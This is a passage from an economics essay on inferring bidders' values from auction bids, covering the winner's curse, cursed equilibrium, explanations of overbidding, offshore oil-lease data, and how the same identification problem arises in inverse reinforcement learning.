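| First session, 4 bidders | 131.0 | 156.0 | 143.5 | 139.1 |
| First session, 8 bidders | 144.1 | 169.1 | 150.3 | 151.3 |
| Second session, 8 bidders | 168.8 | 193.8 | 175.0 | 174.0 |
| Second session, 4 bidders | 147.4 | 172.4 | 159.9 | 153.6 |

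The equilibrium analyst overestimates the value by 17 to 20 kroner every time. An analyst who assumes full cursedness is accurate to within about one krone for groups of eight, but overestimates by 4 and 6 kroner for groups of four.

Estimating χ from variation in group size would have misled the analyst here. Relative to the true value, average bids were only about 0.9 kroner higher in groups of eight than in groups of four, whereas full cursedness predicts a rise of 6.25. The small rise implies a χ of about 0.15. Using that estimate would have put the value 15 to 17 kroner too high, hardly better than assuming equilibrium. The students overbid for some reason that did not depend much on the number of rivals, and the method does not count that overbidding as a mistake.

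Christensen observed the signals and calculated χ directly. The winning bids implied an average χ of 1.76, well above the maximum of 1. He suggests that the least rational bidders bid their signals, ignoring both the bidding trade-off and the value adjustment. This explanation fits the bids better, but he proposed it after seeing them. The winners lost 5.30 kroner per auction on average, so an analyst who assumed equilibrium would also have mistaken losses for large profits.

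### Oil leases, with the oil counted afterwards

Field studies usually start from first-price bids and assume equilibrium. Eyster and Rabin noted in 2005 that most empirical work on bidders' valuations explicitly assumed that bidders avoid the winner's curse. The standard method does not require the analyst to know the distribution of signals. Let G be the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, given that the bidder himself bids b, and let g be the probability density of the highest rival bid at b. A small increase in the bid costs the bidder that amount whenever he wins, which happens with probability G. It also wins him some extra auctions, in proportion to g, and each is worth the object's value minus b. At the best bid the two effects balance, so

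value = b + G/g.

The analyst can estimate G and g from the bids. In the first-price Kagel–Levin auction with six bidders and a = 24, G is 1/6 and g is 1/24, so a bid of 100 implies a value of 104.

With private values, 104 is what the object is worth to the bidder. In a common-value equilibrium, it is v(x,x), the object's expected value if the strongest rival has the same signal as the bidder, which means the bidder's signal was 112. For a fully cursed bidder, 104 is r(x), the value suggested by his signal alone. The formula assumes bidders know how often each bid occurs, as they do in equilibrium and cursed equilibrium, so it does not apply to level-k bidders in general.

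Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter could check the interpretations because they knew what the objects turned out to be worth. They studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970, before anyone had drilled exploratory wells in the area. Twelve large firms and consortia made about 80 percent of the bids, and the tests use only those bids. For each tract, they valued the oil and gas produced until 1991 at prices on the day of the sale and subtracted drilling costs and royalties, discounting at 5 percent a year. In 1982 dollars, the average tract was worth $10.5 million and sold for $6.2 million, leaving the winner about $4.3 million before the cost of preparing bids.

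Their test of equilibrium compares b + G/g with the average realised value of tracts on which a firm bid b and its strongest rival bid about the same. Their test of full cursedness, which they call myopic bidding, instead uses the average value of all tracts on which a firm bid b, whether or not it won. In the six-bidder example, objects on which equilibrium bidders bid 100 would be worth 112 on average, and 104 when the strongest rival tied. For fully cursed bidders, the averages would be 104 and 96.

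Hendricks and colleagues split the tracts by the number of potential bidders, meaning large firms that had shown an interest in the area. On the 752 tracts with seven or more, they could not reject equilibrium over the middle range of bids, though there was some evidence against it below $500,000 and above $10 million. On the 501 tracts with one to six, they clearly rejected it for high bids, because firms seemed to overestimate what the tracts were worth. They rejected full cursedness in both groups. They did not test values of χ between 0 and 1, and an intermediate value might describe the less competitive tracts.

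They estimated how much winning should lower a firm's estimate of a tract's value by comparing the average value of all tracts that received a given bid with the average value of those won at that bid. The average difference was $2.73 million on the less competitive tracts and $6.13 million on the more competitive ones, with standard errors of $1.18 million and $1.61 million. They call this difference the winner's curse, but it measures how much bidders should adjust their estimates, not a mistake they made. Most firms bid well below even the average value of the tracts won. Texaco, however, bid more than the average value of the tracts it bid on.

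If values are instead private, as Li, Perrigne and Vuong had assumed for offshore leases, b + G/g implies from the same bids that winners earned about $20 million per tract, nearly five times the measured average. Hendricks and colleagues consider this implausible because preparing a bid cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars, so firms would have competed such large profits away. They also point out that an exploratory well cost roughly $1 million, so private differences in drilling costs cannot easily explain why the second-highest bid averaged only about 56 percent of the highest.

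Realised values are imperfect evidence of what firms expected. Rising oil prices in the 1970s may have led firms to extract more than anyone planned at the time of the sale, which would make the tracts look too valuable. Hendricks and colleagues also acknowledge that their equality test can wrongly reject equilibrium if firms saw differences between tracts that are missing from the data. These problems would have to be large for the private-value estimate to be plausible.

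### When better objects attract more bidders

The oil data also show why the number of bidders is harder to use outside the laboratory. The average winning bid was $2.76 million on the less competitive tracts and $8.51 million on the more competitive ones. But the more competitive tracts were also worth more, at $12.12 million on average compared with $8.00 million, because promising areas attract more firms. Interpreting the rise in bids as if it came from the Kagel–Levin auction would ignore this difference in value and suggest extreme cursedness.

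Even with fair comparisons, a test based on the number of bidders can mistake cursedness for private values. Estimates of b + G/g should not change with the number of bidders if values are private, but they should fall in a common-value equilibrium because v(x,x) falls as rivals are added. For fully cursed bidders, the estimates equal r(x), which does not depend on the number of rivals. An analyst who assumed equilibrium would therefore conclude that fully cursed bidders in a common-value auction had private values.

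Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2020), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, returned to offshore leases with a model in which firms choose which auctions to enter and bidders see differences between tracts that the analyst does not. They found that common values matter in these auctions, and that ignoring the unseen differences hides much of the evidence for common values. Their method assumes equilibrium bidding, so it accounts for firms selecting better tracts but cannot detect cursed bidders.

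Online auctions raise the same issue, but they have no later measure of value such as oil production. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *The Winner's Curse, Reserve Prices, and Endogenous Entry*, estimated a common-value model from bids in eBay coin auctions. Most bidding took place near the end, so it is reasonable to treat these as sealed-bid second-price auctions. The estimates assume that values and signals follow a particular form of distribution and that bidders adjust their bids correctly for the winner's curse. An earlier version, *Winner Curse, Reserve Prices and Endogenous Entry*, reports that one more expected bidder lowers a bidder's expected profit by 3.2 percent in a typical auction. As in the oil study, this measures how much the curse matters to bidders who allow for it and does not show how many fall victim to it.

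The earlier version also reports slim profit margins and no significant effect of experience on bidding. These findings could mean that even new bidders knew how to adjust for the winner's curse, or that experienced bidders had never learned to. Bids alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the estimated coin values depend on it.

### Should the seller publish what he knows?

A seller often has to decide whether to release information such as a geological survey or an expert's appraisal. Suppose the seller in the six-bidder second-price example can announce the object's true value. Before the announcement, bids average 100 and the second-highest bid, which sets the price, averages about 105.14. After it, winning reveals nothing more about the value, so equilibrium bidders, cursed bidders and level-k types above L0 all bid the announced value. The new price is therefore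 the value the analyst inferred. With private values, the announcement changes nothing.

| Assumed model | Change in average price from announcing the value | Gain from attracting six bidders instead of three, without an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Random L2 | +4.46 | 1.54 |
| Equilibrium | +2.86 | 1.14 |
| Cursed, χ = 0.5 | −1.14 | 3.14 |
| Fully cursed or random L1 | −5.14 | 5.14 |
| Private values | 0 | 5.14 |

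An analyst who assumes equilibrium or random L2 advises the seller to publish his information about the object, while one who assumes a χ above about 0.36 advises him to stay silent. Full cursedness and private values give the same average value of 100 but lead to different advice, because under full cursedness bidders overpay by mistake and an announcement would stop them. The best advertising budget also depends on the model, since extra bidders raise the price far more when bidders ignore what winning reveals.

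The advice also depends on the auction format. By Christensen's formula for first-price revenue, the announcement stops raising revenue at a χ of about 0.43 with six bidders. At a χ of 0.5, it raises the average price with up to four bidders under second-price rules and up to five under first-price rules.

Quantal response makes the prediction less certain. When everyone knows the value and all the others bid exactly that value, a second-price bidder loses nothing by bidding above it. Noisy bidders might therefore keep overbidding after the announcement, and the price could stay above the announced value.

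The choice of model matters less to a seller who can measure the object's value after the auction. If announcing the value beforehand would lead bidders to bid exactly that value, the seller's gain from the announcement equals the average profit the winner would have made without it. Winners of the offshore leases made an average profit of $4.3 million per tract, which suggests that the government would have raised more by publishing good surveys, provided that as many firms still bid. That figure overstates the government's gain to the extent that the profits paid for the firms' own surveys, and also because no survey could have revealed a tract's value exactly.

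## Private-value overbidding: risk aversion, joy of winning or wrong beliefs

People also overbid in first-price auctions with private values, where no winner's curse is possible and cursed equilibrium predicts the same bids as ordinary equilibrium. Some economists attribute the overbidding to what bidders want, such as safety or the pleasure of winning, and others to false beliefs about rivals or the chance of winning. An analyst who sees only the bids must choose an explanation before inferring what the object was worth to each bidder.

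### From a first-price bid to a value

Suppose N bidders draw their values independently. Let G(b) be the probability that any one rival bids less than b, and g(b) the density of that rival's bids. (In the oil-lease formula, G and g described the highest rival bid.) A bid of b beats all the rivals with probability G(b)^(N−1), so a risk-neutral bidder with value v chooses b to maximise

(v − b) G(b)^(N−1).

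Balancing the cost of a slightly higher bid against the profit from the extra wins, as in the oil-lease formula, gives

v = b + G(b)/((N−1)g(b)).

Now suppose he dislikes risk, and his utility from a profit of x is x^(1−r). At r = 0 he is risk-neutral. At r = 0.5 his utility is the square root of the profit, so he is indifferent between a sure $1 and an even chance of $4. He maximises (v − b)^(1−r) G(b)^(N−1), and the same steps give

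v = b + (1−r)G(b)/((N−1)g(b)).

With two bidders whose bids are spread evenly from 0 to 2/3, G(b)/g(b) = b. A bid of 0.4 then implies a value of 0.8 if the bidder is risk-neutral and 0.6 if r = 0.5. Other explanations also imply one of these two values.

| Assumed bidder | Value implied by a bid of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with correct beliefs | 0.8 |
| Random L1 | 0.8 |
| Risk-averse, r = 0.5 | 0.6 |
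| Treats a chance p of winning as p² | 0.6 |
| Feels a regret equal to the missed profit when he loses to a bid below his value | 0.6 |

Random L1 expects evenly spread bids, which happens to be correct here. The bidder who squares his chance of winning maximises (v − b)G(b)². The square root of this expression peaks at the same bid, so his best bid is the same as with r = 0.5. For the bidder with regret, each extra win earns the profit and also avoids an equal regret. This doubles the gain from bidding higher and halves the second term of the formula.

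The last three bidders have the same value, but a seller should treat them differently. Telling bidders their true chance of winning should lower the bids of those who underestimate it, and concealing the winning bid might do the same for those who fear regret. Neither change should affect a risk-averse bidder who already has correct beliefs.

A wrong assumption about bidders' attitude to risk can cost a seller money. If bidders are assumed to be risk neutral, the bids in the example imply values spread evenly from 0 to 4/3, and a seller with no use for the object should set a minimum bid of 2/3. He would expect the object to go unsold a quarter of the time. If r is really 0.5, values only go up to 1, and it would go unsold 44 percent of the time. In procurement, where firms bid to supply something and the lowest bid wins, *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021)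 likewise finds that wrongly imposing risk neutrality would severely mislead inference and policy advice.

### What it takes to estimate risk aversion

In the example, v = (2 − r)b. Every r from 0 up to 1 gives sensible values for the observed bids, so the bids contain no information about r. Campo and colleagues prove in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* that this problem is general. They avoid it by using differences between the objects for sale and by assuming a particular form for the utility function and for part of the distribution of values.

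Variation in the number of bidders can also help. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 30 and everyone has r = 0.5. The highest possible bid is then 24 with three bidders and about 27.3 with six. An analyst who assumes risk neutrality would infer top values of 36 and 32.7 from these bids. If he knows that the values came from the same distribution in both cases, he can reject risk neutrality, because the two top values should be equal. Only r = 0.5 makes them so. The method fails if r changes with the number of bidders, or if better objects attract more bidders.

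### Two sets of values and the cost of a mistake

Bidders might also overbid because they make errors and bidding too high costs them little. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, tested this with two-bidder auctions that differed in the cost of overbidding. The high-value treatment, used in the earlier level-k example, has values of 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 and whole-number equilibrium bids from 0 to 5. The low-value treatment has the same equilibrium bids but values of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11.

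The table gives the expected loss from missing the equilibrium bid by 1 when the rival bids the equilibrium amount. It covers the four values between the lowest and the highest.

| Error | Low values (2, 4, 6, 8) | High values (3, 5, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Bid 1 too high | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Bid 1 too low | 0.08 | 0.25 |

If people make costly errors less often, they should overbid more in the high-value treatment, and Goeree and colleagues found that they did. But people also overbid in the low-value treatment, where bidding too low cost less than bidding too high, so the cost of errors probably doesn't fully explain the overbidding.

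Goeree and colleagues therefore combined quantal response with risk aversion. Their model has two parameters, λ for precision and r for risk aversion, and the estimates of both were highly significant and consistent across the treatments. The estimate of r was around 0.5, similar to those from other auction experiments. According to *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, the model closely fits the distribution of bids as well as the average.

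The difference between treatments is weaker evidence for quantal response than it looks, because risk aversion alone would also produce a difference. A bidder with r = 0.5 who makes no errors and faces a rival bidding the equilibrium amount overbids by 1 at every positive value in the high-value treatment, but only at values of 6 and 8 in the low-value treatment.

Goeree and colleagues also tried joy of winning, an extra utility from being the winner. It fitted reasonably well but significantly worse than risk aversion. One likely reason is that the two predict different patterns of overbidding. If values are spread evenly from 0 and everyone gets the same pleasure w from winning, every equilibrium bid rises by w, including the bid of someone whose value is 0. Risk aversion raises bids in proportion to value, so a bidder with a value of 0 still bids 0.

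Their model with distorted probabilities fitted as well as risk aversion because it was essentially the same model. Turocy and Casón (2015), in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, note that the best-fitting distortion had a shape mathematically equivalent to risk aversion, rather than the inverted S that some psychologists and economists expect, in which people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. First-price bids are therefore poor evidence on whether a person dislikes risk or underrates his chance of winning, and asking bidders directly is a better way to find out. *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities* reports an experiment on how people perceive their chances, and its findings are consistent with a model with both misperception and risk aversion.

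### The same bids without risk aversion

Crawford and Iriberri fitted risk-neutral level-k types to the data of Goeree and colleagues, in which values are not spread evenly, because level-k can differ from equilibrium only in that case. Level-k fitted these bids better than equilibrium or quantal response equilibrium. An analyst who accepted this result would conclude that the bidders were risk-neutral and had wrong beliefs about their rivals.

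But the quantal response model in this comparison was also risk-neutral, so the test left out the model Goeree and colleagues favoured, which includes risk aversion. They added risk aversion because people overbid even where overbidding cost more than underbidding. The comparison therefore shows that false beliefs explain these bids better than errors alone, but not whether they explain them better than risk aversion does.

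Random L1 overbids at only one of the 12 possible values, so part of level-k's advantage may come from treating other overbids as small errors. Against equilibrium bids, which never exceed 5, a bidder with a value of 12 who bids 7 gives up about 1.42 in expected payoff compared with his best bid. A random L1 bidder expects bids anywhere from 0 to 12, so he thinks bidding 7 instead of 6 improves his chance of winning and lowers his expected payoff by only 0.12. An analyst who assumes random L1 can therefore explain the bid as a small error, while one who assumes correct beliefs needs a large error or strong risk aversion.

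Inferring values from level-k bids is harder than the equilibrium formula suggests. With two bidders, random L1 always implies a value of twice the bid, whatever the distribution of actual bids. Truthful L1 expects the rival to bid his value, so the implied value depends on the distribution of values, which the analyst is trying to estimate. The analyst must also estimate the share of bidders of each type. Seeing the same people bid repeatedly provides more information, if the analyst assumes their types do not change. Gillen (2009) and An (2017) study the estimation of level-k auction models.

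### Recovering values that the experimenter assigned

Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable*, treated data from a laboratory auction as if they came from the field. They estimated bidders' values from the bids alone under several models, then compared the estimates with the true values. The data came from an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin with 18 MBA students at the University of Houston. Values were spread evenly from $0 to $30. For each value, a student made one bid to be used if there were three bidders and another to be used if there were six.

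Bajari and Hortaçsu estimated five models, none of them level-k:

- Risk-neutral equilibrium, with all bidders alike.
- Risk-neutral equilibrium in which bidders may differ, and know that they do.
- Equilibrium with risk-averse bidders.
- Risk-neutral logit quantal response equilibrium.
- A learning model, in which bidders estimate their chance of winning from the earlier bids they have seen.

The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions of values. A gap of 0.10 means that the estimated share of values below a given amount is wrong by 10 percentage points on average.

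| Model | 3 bidders | 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, with r set to 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Risk-neutral, bidders may differ | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Risk-neutral, bidders alike | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Quantal response | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Learning | 0.132 | 0.050 |

With three bidders, the simplest risk-neutral model wrongly put many values between $30 and $40, as the formula predicts. With six bidders, the formula's second term is smaller, so a mistaken assumption about risk causes a smaller error.

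The risk-aversion model recovered the values best, but it used information a field analyst would not have. Bajari and Hortaçsu first tried to estimate each student's r from the bids alone, relying on all the students having drawn values from the same distribution. Many of the estimates were above 1, and the highest was 4.24. With r above 1, the formula implies that a bidder values the object at less than he bids. They therefore set r to 0.5 for everybody, a figure earlier researchers had estimated from experiments with known values. In 2003 they preferred the risk-neutral model with differences between bidders, which needed no such assumption.

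That model explains overbidding partly by attributing higher values to aggressive bidders. One student's estimated values were about 1.2 times his true ones, and Bajari and Hortaçsu suggest he may have got a thrill from winning. They had no way to test this, and concede that such bidders may be inattentive or unskilled. An analyst with only field data would report that he valued the objects more than other people did.

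Quantal response did worst overall. It cannot be estimated without variation in the number of bidders, because any set of bids can be explained just as well by values from the risk-neutral formula and perfect precision. Even with that variation, it estimated the top value at $38.12 with three bidders and the bottom value at $8.44 with six. A bidder with a low value and five rivals almost never wins, so the logit rule makes him nearly indifferent among many bids, and his value is hard to infer from his bid. The real students were less erratic, and none bid above his value. Adding risk aversion gave an extremely poor fit. Goeree and colleagues had an easier task, since they knew the values and estimated only λ and r.

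*Knowing me, imagining you* (Breitmoser, 2016) cites the published version, *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable* (Bajari and Hortaçsu, 2005), as evidence that risk aversion captures private-value bidding. The 2003 results already show how well r = 0.5 recovers the values, but they do not show that the students were averse to risk, since distorted probabilities or regret would change the formula in the same way.

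### Is r a taste for risk?

If r measures a person's taste for risk, it should not depend on how many rivals he has. Bajari and Hortaçsu used the true values to estimate r for each student. The average was about 0.53 in auctions with three bidders and 0.22 in auctions with six, and the estimate fell for 16 of the 18 students. For a student with a value of $20 and five rivals, the difference between these averages changes the bid by about a dollar.

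Bajari and Hortaçsu note that the numbers could be reconciled if people are less risk-averse when less money is at stake. This would require a more flexible utility function than economists had used for these auctions. The same fall in r also counts against a fixed distortion of probabilities and a fixed strength of regret. But the students' bids rose in proportion to their values, with an intercept close to zero in almost every case, which supports all three explanations over a constant joy of winning.

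Another test is whether the same people show the same r in other tasks. Holt and Sherman, in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, fitted a model of naive bidders to a common-value auction and inferred a level of risk aversion close to the one they measured in a separate private-value exercise. A stable risk preference would produce this match, but a habit of bidding high in both tasks could too. Dorsey and Razzolini compared bids in first-price auctions with choices between lotteries that offered the same chances and prizes. Crawford and Iriberri report that people in that study also overbid in the lotteries, but less than in the auctions. Risk aversion should have had the same effect in both, so it can explain at most part of the overbidding.

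Risk aversion should lower bids in a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid, yet Kagel and Levin found in 1993 that people bid above the risk-neutral prediction. Kagel and Roth had argued in 1992 that risk aversion could not be the only cause of overbidding in first-price auctions and might not be the main one. The 2016 paper *overbidding in first price private value* reviews this view alongside several rival explanations.

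Some of the overbidding may be learned. Neugebauer and Selten had people bid against computers that bid at random. On their first attempts, more people underbid than overbid, and their later bids depended heavily on whether they were told the highest rival bid. This favours regret as an explanation, since a bidder can regret a missed profit only if he learns about it. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay also found that people cared about profits they had missed by losing, but not about money they had wasted by bidding more than necessary. Breitmoser argues that a risk-averse bidder would weigh both.

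### Assuming that others have the same value

Breitmoser's own explanation is that people overestimate how similar their rivals are to them, a bias psychologists call false consensus. A bidder puts weight ρ on the belief that all his rivals have exactly his value, and weight 1 − ρ on the correct distribution. The bidder is right about how a person with any given value bids.

If everyone with his value made the same bid, he would expect to beat these imagined rivals by bidding a little more. No single bid can therefore be an equilibrium, and bidders must randomise. A bidder's lowest bid never beats a rival who has the same value and randomises in the same way, so it must be the risk-neutral best reply to the real distribution. All his other bids are higher. In the earlier example, a bidder with a value of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.5 would bid between 0.30 and about 0.52. The bid of 0.4 could then come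 from any value between about 0.45 and 0.8.

Breitmoser refitted the bids from seven experiments with private and common values. Projection, his name for this mistake, fitted best, and also best predicted bids in experiments he had not used to estimate it. The estimate of ρ stayed at around 0.5 as people gained experience. He found that people did randomise, with most bids near the top of the range they used, as projection predicts. With common values, a bidder who thinks that his rivals share his signal underestimates what their bids reveal, so the same error produces a winner's curse.

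Projection is the simplest explanation of the two kinds of overbidding, because it needs no special preferences and only one false belief. Breitmoser assumed that people imagine that their rivals' values are exactly the same as their own, because allowing for similar values would have added parameters to the model. Projection cannot explain overbidding in second-price auctions with private values, where beliefs about rivals do not affect the best bid.

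### Between private and common values

Turocy and Cason varied the type of value and the payment rule in one experiment, in which 192 students at the University of East Anglia bid in pairs. Each student received a signal between £0.20 and £10. The object was worth (1 − γ) times the student's own signal plus γ times the rival's, with γ equal to 0 for private values, 1/4 for an intermediate case and 1/2 for a common value. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal x bids x/2 in a first-price auction and x in a second-price auction for every γ, so any effect of γ on bids is a departure from equilibrium.

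With private values, first-price revenue was far above the equilibrium prediction, but second-price revenue was only slightly above it. Joy of winning would raise expected revenue by the same amount under both rules, so it cannot be the main cause. Risk aversion and projection both predict overbidding under first-price rules only. Neither explains why some students overbid in the second-price auctions. They may have enjoyed winning or misunderstood the rule.

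Risk aversion should stop mattering when γ is 1/2. In that auction, raising a first-price bid b adds a chance of earning x/2 − b and leaves the chance of every larger profit unchanged, so any bidder who prefers more money to less should raise his bid until x/2 − b is zero. If differences in risk aversion were the main reason people with the same signal bid differently, the student with the higher signal should have won more often in the common-value auctions than in the private-value ones, but he won less often. But Turocy and Cason estimated that more than half of the students were either fully cursed or not cursed at all, and such differences would make common-value bids vary even if risk aversion caused the variation in private-value bids.

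Revenue was highest in the intermediate case under both rules, which neither equilibrium nor cursed equilibrium predicts. Turocy and Cason account for this with a model in which bidders are cursed to different degrees and give too little weight to the cost of bidding higher. Underweighting that cost by a fixed factor multiplies the second term of the value formula by the same factor, just as 1 − r does. Their estimates therefore measure the overbidding that cursedness doesn't explain, but don't identify its cause.

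### Using only the fact of overbidding

Because there is no agreed explanation for overbidding, Grundl (2023) infers values without choosing one. The method uses the restriction that people overbid, which is consistent with risk-neutral equilibrium and with every model of overbidding. In the two-bidder example, if the analyst assumes only that nobody bids less than the risk-neutral best reply or more than his value, a bid of 0.4 implies a value between 0.4 and 0.8. This range contains every answer in the earlier table.

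This caution leaves a wide range, and even these limits can fail. Someone who enjoys winning may bid more than the object is worth to him in money, and a truthful L1 bidder underbids in the low-value treatment of Goeree and colleagues. The analyst also cannot tell whether the bidder dislikes risk, fears regret or misjudges his rivals.

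## What the case shows about inferring rewards with a wrong model of choice

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem as the auction analyst. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find rewards that would lead a machine to act well.

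Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its purpose. A wrong reward does no harm in a machine built to imitate a good driver, as long as the machine drives well, but learning what the driver wants requires the right reward. An analyst who asks what an object was worth to a bidder also needs the right reward.

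Any such estimate depends on a model of choice. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person in situation s takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(βQ*(s,a)).

Here Q*(s,a) is the total reward he can expect if he takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. For a single sealed bid, Q* is the bid's expected payoff, so the formula is the logit rule of quantal response equilibrium with β in place of λ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that economists' models of decisions over time lead to a closely related rule. The analyst then looks for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable.

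### Several agents at once

With several agents, inferring rewards becomes inverse game theory, which *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes as finding the payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium. Nash equilibrium is a poor basis for this because a game can have several equilibria and many payoffs can fit the same play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the quantal response equilibrium is unique, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates the players' rewards and their precision together. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) instead recovers every reward function that could have produced the observed equilibrium.

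Rewards remain ambiguous even when the equilibrium is unique. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it can be impossible to recover the exact reward from one fixed pair of strategies, and aims only for a reward that leads to the same best responses. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), observing an agent in two sufficiently different groups narrows down its rewards, but less so if the agent also cares about how the others do.

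Quantal response equilibrium allows for errors but assumes correct beliefs, so methods built on it cannot represent a cursed bidder. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) treats observed play as only approximately in equilibrium. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) calls the choice of equilibrium or behavioural concept a central challenge. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes work from 2015 on online ad auctions that assumed only that bidders learn from experience until no fixed alternative would have served them better. That assumption may suit advertisers who bid constantly, but not students in their first few auctions.

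### A bonus that does not exist

In a second-price Kagel–Levin auction with six bidders and a signal interval 24 wide, suppose every bidder is fully cursed and cares only about money. A bidder with signal x then bids x. An analyst knows the signals, assumes equilibrium, and allows for a pleasure in winning of unknown size w. Equilibrium bids would be x − 8 + w, so he infers that winning is worth an extra 8. His model fits every bid exactly, even though the bidders get no pleasure from winning.

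An analyst who assumed Boltzmann rationality would still have inferred the wrong payoffs. Under that model, errors scatter bids around the best one, but these bids show no scatter. If the analyst calculates payoffs from the rivals' actual bids, a bidder who gets an extra 8 from winning does best to bid exactly x. The data would therefore suggest both that the bidder gets this extra 8 and that he makes no errors.

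The mistake appears when the number of bidders changes.

| Bidders | Actual bid | Bid predicted with a bonus of 8 | Bonus that would fit the actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x | x + 4 | 4 |
| 4 | x | x + 2 | 6 |
| 6 | x | x | 8 |
| 10 | x | x − 1.6 | 9.6 |

With three bidders, the analyst expects the winner to pay 4 more than the object is worth, but the winner actually breaks even on average. The analyst also mispredicts the effect of announcing the object's value. With six bidders, the analyst expects people to bid 8 more than the announced value, which would raise the average price by 2.86. Cursed bidders would bid the announced value, and the average price would fall by 5.14.

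The analyst would also misjudge how well the bidders are doing. A winner loses 5.14 on average, but the analyst adds 8 for the pleasure of winning and concludes that the winner gains 2.86. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the general problem. When behaviour does not come from the assumed decision model, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's own.

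### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The analyst could repair his model by letting the pleasure grow with the number of rivals, as the last column of the table does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can always make this kind of repair. They call the process that turns a person's wants into actions his planner. If his reward function is R and his planner is p, his behaviour π is p(R). The observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. Their argument has five steps:

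1. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. A planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward always will. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
2. Scientists usually escape such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.
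3. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that he gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he does. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must contain.
4. For any explanation, an equally good one reverses both parts. Someone who tries to get what he wants acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and does everything he can to avoid it. The two descriptions are about equally long.
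5. A sensible explanation, which agrees with our judgements about which actions were mistakes, is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable, and cannot get these from observation. They acknowledge that the fifth step is a conjecture. They support it with examples such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about which choices are irrational.

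### The argument applied to the auctions

Here are four explanations of someone who bids his signal whatever the number of rivals.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | Overlooks what winning reveals |
| Money, plus a pleasure in winning equal to the correct value adjustment | Makes no mistakes |
| Nothing | Always bids his signal |
| To lose money | Overlooks what winning reveals, and picks the bid that seems worst for his goal |

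All four explanations fit the bids equally well, so the first step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds. Simplicity helps more than their conclusion might suggest, because it counts against the explanation in which the bidder gets a strange pleasure that follows the formula a(N−2)/(2N). But as their argument predicts, the sensible explanation is longer than the one in which he wants nothing, and at least as long as the one in which he wants to lose money.

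A laboratory experiment provides the missing fact, because the experimenter decides what each outcome pays. We still have to assume that participants prefer more money to less. Charness and Levin's lottery test suggests that they do, at least when they can easily see the consequences of a choice. This interpretation assumes that people choose what they want when the choice is easy, a modest normative assumption that few people would dispute.

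Even when experimenters know what bidders are paid, bidders may enjoy winning, so experimenters have to change something else to test for this. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, announcing the lowest signal reduced revenue in large groups, although it should not have made winning less enjoyable. A defender of the pleasure explanation could add that this pleasure also depends on how much bidders know, but each such addition makes the explanation more complicated.

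The auctions also give some support to the fifth step. Cursed equilibrium looks simple because it has only one parameter, χ, but the best estimate of χ changed sharply between rounds of the experiment by Brocas and colleagues. A full account of these students' mistakes would need many more parameters.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation. Real analysts have only a few bids from each person and often don't have the signals behind them. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that standard methods can produce misleading rewards when the records lack observations that the decision-maker had. A single average bid implied values from 91.5 to 109.6 because the signals were missing.

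### How wrong can the model be?

The argument so far allows any planner. A more practical question is how much damage a particular wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper defines this precisely. Let f be the model the analyst assumes and g the process that actually turns rewards into behaviour. If the true reward is R*, the analyst observes g(R*) and infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to this error if every reward the analyst could infer this way is equivalent to R*. The paper considers two meanings of "equivalent". Two rewards can be equivalent because they have the same best behaviour, or because they rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

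| Assumed model | The best behaviour is right if | The whole ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
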